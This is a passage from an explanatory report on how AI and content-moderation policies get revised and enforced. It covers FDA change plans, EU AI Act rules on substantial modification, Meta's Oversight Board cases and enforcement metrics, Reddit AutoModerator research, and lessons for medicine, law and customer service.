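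Old versions also need safe storage. Agent Gym saves a dated backup before every change and lets people disable a rule without deleting it, which preserves the rule's history. But the July incident at xAI shows that unused instructions can take effect again if the live software can still load them. The forum should keep retired policy text in an archive that the live system cannot read.

### Planned changes to medical devices in the United States

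For some systems, the operator also needs a regulator's permission before releasing a revision. In the United States, the maker of an AI medical device may need new authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If every retraining required new authorization, a maker might leave known errors in place to avoid the delay.

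If the maker of a medical device submits a predetermined change control plan with the device and the FDA authorizes both, the maker can later make the changes described in the plan without a new submission. Congress added these plans to the law in December 2022. According to the guidance that the FDA finalized for AI devices in December 2024, a plan has three parts.

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the maker intends to make.
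- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, including the results that a new version must achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and considers how the changes affect one another.

In February 2020, the FDA authorized Caption Guidance, which helps users such as nurses take ultrasound images of the heart. It was an early example of a product authorized with a plan for future modifications.

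Suppose a hospital uses a device that warns staff when a patient is deteriorating, and its doctors find that the warnings come too late for elderly patients. If the maker's plan allows retraining on data from more elderly patients, the maker can use the doctors' corrections and release the new version once it passes the planned tests. If the doctors also want the device to recommend drug doses, that change falls outside the plan because it gives the device a new purpose. The plan also doesn't authorize the hospital to make its own changes to the device.

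### Logging and modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in medical devices. Forum moderation is not listed as high-risk, so the pharmacist's revision would not need approval under the Act, though a similar edit to a hiring tool might.

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, partly to help identify risks and substantial modifications. The provider, usually the system's developer, and the organization using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The provider must also describe relevant changes it has made to the system in its technical documentation. These duties overlap with the forum's audit trail but do not require a full explanation of every decision.

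A high-risk system that undergoes a substantial modification legally becomes a new system, so it must go through another conformity assessment to check that it meets the AI Act's requirements. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

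As with the FDA's plans, the provider can assess certain changes in advance. The Act makes this explicit for systems that continue to learn after release. Schnurr, whose paper is part of a project supported by companies including Apple and Microsoft, notes that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. He applies the test to a retailer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants.

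| Change to the hiring tool | Is a new assessment needed? |
|---|---|
| A change that the provider described and assessed in advance | Probably not, if the results stay within the assessed limits |
| Retraining on the latest applications of the same kind | Unclear, especially if accuracy shifts between demographic groups |
| New scoring weights or a lower cut-off, set through the supplier's own controls | Unclear |
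| Use for all the retailer's jobs instead of only entry-level ones | Unclear |
| A new base model that significantly changes accuracy | Depends on whether the first assessment anticipated it |
| Use for internal promotions, with staff records and video analysis added | Probably yes |

A cut-off may look like an ordinary setting to a personnel expert, but changing it can affect who gets an interview as much as retraining the model can. Changes to prompts, filters and safety thresholds can also have large effects. If the retailer substantially modifies the system itself, it legally becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. An expert at a company that bought its system should therefore ask the supplier which edits the original assessment covers.

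Schnurr cites the EU's general guide on product rules, which allows a provider to reuse earlier tests and documents in a new assessment for parts that the modification did not affect. A good audit trail would make it easier to show which parts those are.

The legal test can also miss regressions that a change to one system causes in another. In another of Schnurr's examples, one hospital program estimates the risk of surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide when to alert ward staff. The first program's supplier recalibrates it to be more accurate for elderly patients, as its approved plan allows. The risk scores now mean something slightly different, so the ward program may give worse warnings even though nobody changed it. The hospital would have to test both programs together to notice.

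The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment signed on July 8, 2026, postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight. The rules for hiring, education, credit and similar uses now start on December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on August 2, 2028. The amendment entered into force on July 27, according to the National Law Review (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline still gave both start dates when it was updated on October 21, 2026.

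Revisions can also determine whether an older system has to comply with the Act. Its transitional provisions exempt most high-risk systems already in use when the rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Correcting a typing error would not count as such a change, but replacing the base model might. As of June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification, so providers had no dependable list of edits that need a new assessment.

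## How content platforms revise and enforce their policies

Large social media platforms revise their policies often and must then get thousands of reviewers and many automated systems to follow the new version. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is unusually well documented because users can appeal its decisions to an independent Oversight Board, which explains its rulings. Meta must obey the Board's rulings on individual posts but can reject its policy recommendations. The Board's explanations often show which step of a policy change went wrong. Because the Board chooses cases that point to wider problems, its cases show how enforcement fails but can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

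### From a decision to its enforcement

Pressure to change a rule can come from researchers, advocacy groups, news events or the Oversight Board. Facebook's *Responding to the Oversight Board's First Decisions* (2021) describes how the company's policy team reviews each of the Board's recommendations and decides whether to send it to the Policy Forum, which considers changes to the public rules. Facebook promised to reply publicly within 30 days, but that deadline did not cover any resulting rule change.

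Palla and colleagues describe how platforms turn general public rules into policies for particular products, and then into detailed guidelines for the people who label content. Reviewers and classifiers depend on these policies and guidelines, so when a public rule changes, they can keep applying the old version until someone updates both.

| Step | What has to change | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
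| Evidence and consultation | The company's view of the problem | The company announces a decision before studying its effects |
| Public rule | The published wording, in every language | Translations appear late |
| Internal guidance | Detailed instructions and exceptions | An exception gets lost |
| Reviewer training | How people apply the rule | Reviewers keep applying the old rule |
| Relabeling | Old examples used for training and tests | Outdated labels teach the old rule |
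| Automated systems | Classifiers, stored images, thresholds or prompts | Software repeats an old decision |
| Measurement | The definition of a correct decision | Broad categories hide the rule that changed |
| Appeals | The standard for reconsidering a decision | The system that made the mistake also judges the appeal |

### Exceptions that reviewers did not apply

In 2017, Facebook told its reviewers to allow discussion of the prison conditions of people it had designated as dangerous. It did so partly because of international concern about Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party who is in prison in Turkey. When Facebook moved to a new review system in 2018, it failed to transfer this exception.

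The Oversight Board's *Öcalan's isolation* describes how Facebook discovered the mistake three years later. In early 2021, two reviewers decided that an Instagram post encouraging discussion of Öcalan's solitary confinement broke the rules. The user appealed to the Board, and Facebook found the missing guidance while preparing its response. Users could not have pointed out the mistake earlier because the public rules had never mentioned the exception. Facebook said it had no technical means of counting the posts reviewers had removed without the guidance.

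The Oversight Board worried that these removals had also made Facebook's classifiers less accurate, and recommended excluding them from the training data where necessary. The Board later recorded that Meta declined to re-evaluate its automated enforcement because the guidance did not directly affect its performance. This does not fully answer the concern, because if Meta trained classifiers on reviewers' decisions, the wrong removals could have affected them even though the guidance itself did not.

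Reviewers can also misapply an existing exception. In January 2022, an Urdu-language newspaper in India posted a report that the Taliban had announced schools for girls would reopen. Meta banned praise of the Taliban but allowed news reporting about it. According to the Oversight Board's *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022), two Urdu-speaking reviewers judged the post to be praise, which Meta defined very broadly. Meta could not explain their mistake because reviewers did not have to record their reasons.

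The post then went into a queue for reviewing decisions that might be wrong. Meta had fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers for this queue, and none of them got to the post. Meta restored it five weeks after removing it, once the Board had selected the case.

The Board also found that Meta had missed its six-week target for translating a change to the same policy. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post from a News Outlet* attributes the delay to staff keeping the section on the policy's purpose in a separate draft from the rules. Meta decided to combine the drafts and audit its translations every quarter. It was also exploring tags that reviewers could use to record when they allowed a post under an exception. Meta had not previously asked reviewers to record this because doing so takes time, but without these records a platform can't easily measure whether its reviewers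 understand an exception.

### An old post under a new rule

On October 12, 2020, Facebook explicitly banned content that denied or distorted the Holocaust. The Oversight Board's *Holocaust Denial* (2024) traces what happened to one such cartoon, which an Instagram user had posted a month before the ban.

Users reported the post four times before the change and twice afterwards. Under the new rule, Meta should have removed it after either of the later reports. Instead, an automated system closed one report, and a human reviewer wrongly cleared the post on May 25, 2023, more than two and a half years after the change. The person who had reported the post appealed, but an automated system closed the appeal. Meta removed the post only after the Board took up the case.

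The software that closed the report and the appeal was meant to close reports that did not seem high-risk, and was not applying an old definition of hate speech. Meta had introduced it early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when fewer reviewers were available, and it was still running three years later. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) likewise announced that reviewers would spend less time on minor reports about posts few people saw. The Holocaust post had fewer than 500 views. Giving such posts low priority makes sense, but a new rule may then never be applied to them.

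Meta could not tell the Board how well it was enforcing the ban because reviewers labeled violations only as "hate speech". The Board recommended more specific labels. The Board also learned that Meta did not log changes to its internal guidance the way it logged changes to the public rules. An investigator might therefore be unable to find out what reviewers had been told at a given time.

Meta and the Board disagreed about which posts the new rule affected. The Board thought the post in this case had already broken an older rule against mocking victims of hate crimes, while Meta thought it had been allowed. Anyone building a policy delta for the change would have had to resolve that disagreement first.

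The Board accepted that Meta could remove old posts under a new rule, but did not accept that it should penalize users for posts that were allowed when they wrote them. A platform therefore needs to store two dates, because it should use the current policy to decide whether a post stays up, and the policy on the day of posting to decide whether its author deserves a penalty.

### Successful appeals that did not correct the system

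Meta also keeps banks of images it has decided to remove. When someone posts a matching image, software removes it automatically. A single mistaken entry can therefore affect many later posts, like a wrong precedent in a case library such as CaseLaw's.

The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes a case in which Meta wrongly added a political cartoon to one of these banks. 215 users appealed the removal of their copies, and 98% of them won. Meta corrected those individual removals but didn't take the cartoon out of the bank until the case reached the Board, so the software could keep removing new copies.

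The Oversight Board recommended that Meta reassess any image that attracts many successful appeals, and limit how long a mistaken entry can stay in an image bank during review. The forum could similarly suspend a stored case after, say, three successful appeals against decisions based on it.

Appeals are less useful when the same software judges them. In another Oversight Board case, Meta's automated systems removed a wartime video, then rejected the user's appeal because classifiers were highly confident that the video broke the rules. But a classifier can be highly confident and still wrong, especially about content unlike its training data. Appeals and reports also work better for people with connections. SMEX, a digital rights group, describes a journalist targeted by online abuse who had to use contacts inside Meta to get the content reviewed.

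### What Meta changed in January 2025

On January 7, 2025, Meta renamed its hate-speech policy "Hateful Conduct" and allowed more speech under it. It also decided to focus its proactive searches on illegal content and severe violations, and to rely more on users' reports for other violations.

The Oversight Board's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025) compares the old and new rules on gender identity. Some of the changes affected reviewers' decisions much more than others.

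| Subject | Before January 7 | After January 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements that a protected group does not or should not exist | Banned | No specific ban |
| Claims that people are mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation | No published exemption | Exempt from the ban on insults |
| Calls to exclude people from sports because of gender | Allowed by unpublished guidance | Allowed by the public rule |
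| Calls to exclude people from bathrooms because of gender | Allowed by unpublished guidance, but only after a post was escalated to a specialist team | Allowed by the public rule, and all reviewers leave such posts up |

Meta's reviewers were already allowing calls for exclusion from sports before the public rules changed, so comparing only the public rules would make this seem new. The change on bathrooms was more substantial, because ordinary reviewers could now leave up posts that had previously needed a specialist's decision.

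Even a careful reader could not always predict how the old rule applied. When the Board considered two videos that misgendered transgender people, all its members agreed that neither broke the new Hateful Conduct policy, but a minority thought both had broken the old one.

The Board published these decisions with nine others on April 23, 2025. The Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* criticizes Meta for announcing the January changes hastily, outside its regular procedure, and without saying whether it had studied their effects on human rights. The Board made 17 recommendations across all the cases. It asked Meta to assess how the changes affected groups such as LGBTQIA+ people and immigrants, and whether less automated detection would do more harm in countries in crisis. Verfassungsblog (2025), a legal blog, notes that the Board's first reaction in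 January was much milder.

These criticisms are more about how Meta made the changes than about their measured effects. None of the 11 outcomes depended on the new rules, so the decisions are not evidence of the rules' effects.

### What Meta's later reports showed

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been wrong, not counting action against large spam attacks. With the stated aim of making fewer mistakes, Meta then switched off some error-prone automated systems, gave other classifiers more information, and required greater confidence before a removal. In some cases it also added rounds of review.

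By the end of March 2025, Meta had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 75% since the effort to reduce mistakes began. Removing less content would reduce mistakes even if reviewers and software judged no better. If a platform goes from 1,000 removals with 150 mistakes to 500 removals with 75 mistakes, it has halved its mistakes, but still only 85% of its removals are correct. Meta did remove less content. According to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, the lowest figure since 2018.

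Precision is a better measure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported it for the first time, at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of June 2026. The estimate for December 2024 implies a precision of 80% to 90%, so Meta's removals have probably become more accurate, though by less than the 75% figure suggests. For example, if the share of wrong removals fell from 15% to 9%, mistakes could fall by 75% only if Meta also removed less than half as much content as before. The comparison is rough because the 75% figure covers only the United States and the precision figures are global.

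Precision doesn't measure the violations that Meta misses. To track those, Meta estimates prevalence, the share of all views that go to violating content. The table shows its estimates for violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06% to 0.07% | Not applicable |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | People shared more of it, and Meta was working to reduce mistakes |
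| Spring 2025 | Higher, but the summary gives no figure | The changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Summer 2025 | 0.19% to 0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and procedures, which affected how reviewers labeled the samples |
| Late 2025 | 0.15% to 0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Spring 2026 | 0.20% to 0.21% | Real-world events |

Prevalence tripled in 18 months, but nobody outside Meta can tell how much of the rise came from its policy. The new enforcement clearly contributed, since Meta said so and tightened its guidance in response. But Meta also changed how reviewers labeled the samples, which altered the measure. In March 2026, Meta announced in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that AI would help measure prevalence in the next reports, which may make comparisons even harder. Meta could separate these causes by having the new reviewers or models grade an old sample,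 as researchers have proposed for AI judges.

The same report mentions a software bug that briefly more than doubled wrong removals in late 2025. A regular test on fixed cases might have caught it, though Meta does not say how it found the bug.

Prevalence is an especially poor measure of the effect of making a policy more permissive. Suppose posts calling gay people mentally ill became twice as common after January 2025. These posts would not raise the prevalence of hateful conduct, because the new rule allows them. To measure the effect of the change, Meta would have to judge the same sample of posts under both the old and new policies, as Pinterest can do with its versioned labels.

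### Volunteers who maintain their own rules

On Reddit, volunteers run the communities and write many of the rules that software enforces. They use AutoModerator, a program that checks each post or comment against conditions such as the words it contains or the age of its author's account. In 2019, Shagun Jhaver, Iris Birman, Eric Gilbert and Amy Bruckman published a study based on more than a year of working as Reddit moderators and interviews with 16 other moderators.

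The moderators could change the rules without asking an engineer, but some required regular expressions, the text patterns that RuleChef also uses, so the few volunteers with technical skills wrote many of the rules. Other moderators borrowed rules from communities that had already dealt with the same problem. But a word that signals abuse in one community may be harmless in another, and AutoModerator cannot use context to tell the difference, so moderators had to keep checking for wrong removals and adjusting the rules. Jhaver and colleagues called for a shared repository of rules and for audit tools to show how well each rule was working.

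In 2023, Jean Song and colleagues surveyed and interviewed moderators and found that they could not estimate what a rule would do before switching it on, and struggled to work out which part to change when it went wrong. The researchers built ModSandbox, which tests a rule on existing posts, picks out likely mistakes and highlights the part of the rule responsible. In a comparative study, it helped moderators find errors quickly and improve their rules.

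Language models remove the need for regular expressions, but early tests on Reddit's rules were discouraging. In 2024, Mahi Kolla and colleagues tested LLM-Mod on 744 posts from nine communities. It left 92.3% of harmless posts alone but caught only 43.1% of violations, mostly those it could recognize from keywords. LLM-Mod used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and newer models catch far more. The study tested the model without volunteer moderators, so it does not show whether they would revise a written policy better than they revise a list of patterns.

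That question matters because volunteers who leave moderation to a model may lose practice, as Neumann and colleagues warn. They could edit the rules more easily but might not know which edit they need.

### OpenAI's claim of "months to hours"

In August 2023, OpenAI said that GPT-4 could shorten the cycle of revising a content policy from months to hours. Policy experts would write a policy and label a small set of examples as a reference. GPT-4 would then label the same examples without access to the experts' labels. Where the labels differed, the experts would prompt GPT-4 to explain its labels, clarify the policy and repeat the process. Once they were satisfied, they could use GPT-4 to moderate content directly or have it label examples to train a smaller, cheaper classifier.

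This makes it much faster to find out whether a draft is clear and to put the new wording into effect. Tian and colleagues make the same point about Pinterest, where engineers can change a model's decisions in seconds by editing its prompt, while retraining a global workforce is slow and expensive. But experts still have to gather evidence, consult the people affected, agree on the policy and label the golden set. Neumann and colleagues add that each new prompt needs evaluation and trials before release.

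Suppose a policy change takes six weeks of consultation, two weeks of drafting, and twelve weeks of relabeling, retraining and testing. If a language model reduces the last stage to one day, the whole change takes about eight weeks instead of twenty. The figure of "hours" applies only to that last stage. A platform with human reviewers also has to train them on the new policy, or people and software will apply different policies.

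Later evidence is mostly about accuracy. In OpenAI's own 2023 comparison, GPT-4 performed about as well as lightly trained moderators but worse than experienced ones. Revising a policy quickly is also of limited use if the model doesn't follow the revised text, which was a common failure in the *PolicyShiftGuard* tests.

Meta has reported more encouraging results. In early 2025 it said that language models were beginning to outperform people in selected policy areas. By mid-2026, according to Meta, using them to close enforcement gaps had helped reduce the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in six months. This is field evidence of better enforcement, but Meta does not report how long it takes to update those models after a rule change. OpenAI did not publish a dated record of a complete revision either, so the speed of the whole cycle remains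 largely unmeasured.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can most easily check the wording of public rules. Open Terms Archive, a project that records changes to online terms, documented Meta's new text of January 7, including the permission to call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation. Schneider (2025) also noticed in *Meta removes many hate speech protections* that Meta had deleted every reference to offline violence that online hate speech might cause. Such a record cannot show unpublished guidance, so it would have missed the old exception for sports.

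Outsiders can also report posts and see what happens. ADL, an organization that campaigns against antisemitism, lobbied Facebook to ban Holocaust denial. ADL's *One Year After Ban, Holocaust Denial Remains on Facebook* describes a post calling the Holocaust a fraud, which Facebook judged to be within its rules a year after the ban. A few deliberately chosen posts can show that enforcement has gaps, but not how large the gaps are.

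Researchers can get quantitative data on enforcement from the European Union's database of moderation decisions, which opened in September 2023 and which anyone can download. Under the Digital Services Act, an online platform that restricts a user's content must normally explain why, and must send a version of that explanation to the database. Each entry gives the kind of restriction, the legal or policy reason, the dates, and whether software detected the content or made the decision.

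A researcher could use these entries to count Meta's restrictions for hateful speech in the EU before and after January 2025 and to see whether the share of automated decisions changed. But the count could fall because the rule became more permissive, the threshold for removal rose, or users posted less hateful speech. The entries do not include the posts themselves, so the researcher cannot relabel the posts under the old policy. Posts that a platform leaves up have no entry, and these posts matter most after a rule becomes more permissive.

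The entries also depend on what platforms choose to report. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci examined 353 million entries that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. They found many inconsistencies within the database and between it and the platforms' own transparency reports. X had the most inconsistencies.

Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* says the company has given more researchers access to its Content Library, which they can use to study trends in what people post. Data on the accuracy of moderation decisions is harder to get. The Oversight Board reports that when it asked Meta to publish its internal audits of hate-speech enforcement, Meta offered to share accuracy data confidentially instead. Outsiders can therefore often establish that a rule changed and that removals fell, but not whether the remaining removals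 became more accurate.

### Lessons for medicine, law and customer service

Several of Meta's failures could happen in any organization that revises a model. A hospital that moves its drafting assistant to new software could lose an exception for patients with kidney disease, just as Facebook lost its guidance on prisoners. The hospital should list every place that holds a copy of a policy and test each exception after the move. A bank that repeatedly refunds customers after the same wrong answer should also correct the stored answer. Temporary measures, such as skipping some reviews during a staff shortage, need an end date.

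Other methods depend on a platform's size. Meta can estimate a prevalence of 0.07% because people view its content billions of times. A clinic whose model drafts 200 letters a week has too few cases to measure such rare errors, so it has to rely more on deliberately difficult test cases.

Appeals are also a less reliable source of corrections outside content moderation. A user notices when a post disappears and can usually get it back, but a patient may never learn that a letter left out a warning, and correcting it later does not undo the harm. A client who receives plausible but wrong legal advice is in much the same position. Medicine and law therefore need more review before the output reaches patients or clients.

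Platforms and hospitals also differ in what makes an answer correct. A platform decides what its own policy bans, so its policy specialists can settle a disputed label. Doctors can agree on a guideline and a model can follow it perfectly, but patients may still do badly if the guideline is wrong. So a hospital has to check patient outcomes as well as whether the model agreed with its experts.

Old policies also stay relevant for longer in some fields than in content moderation. Meta applies its current rules to every post on its platforms, whatever the date. But a lawyer may need the law that was in force when an accident happened, and a shop may owe a customer the refund terms from the day of purchase. Replacing the old text would make the model wrong about these cases, so it needs both versions and the dates on which each applies.

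Few hospitals, law firms or shops have a team whose only job is to write and test policies for a model. Many will depend on one or two interested specialists, as Reddit communities depend on the few volunteers who can write AutoModerator rules. These organizations need tools that preview the effect of a policy change, and someone else who understands the rules well enough to maintain them if a specialist leaves.
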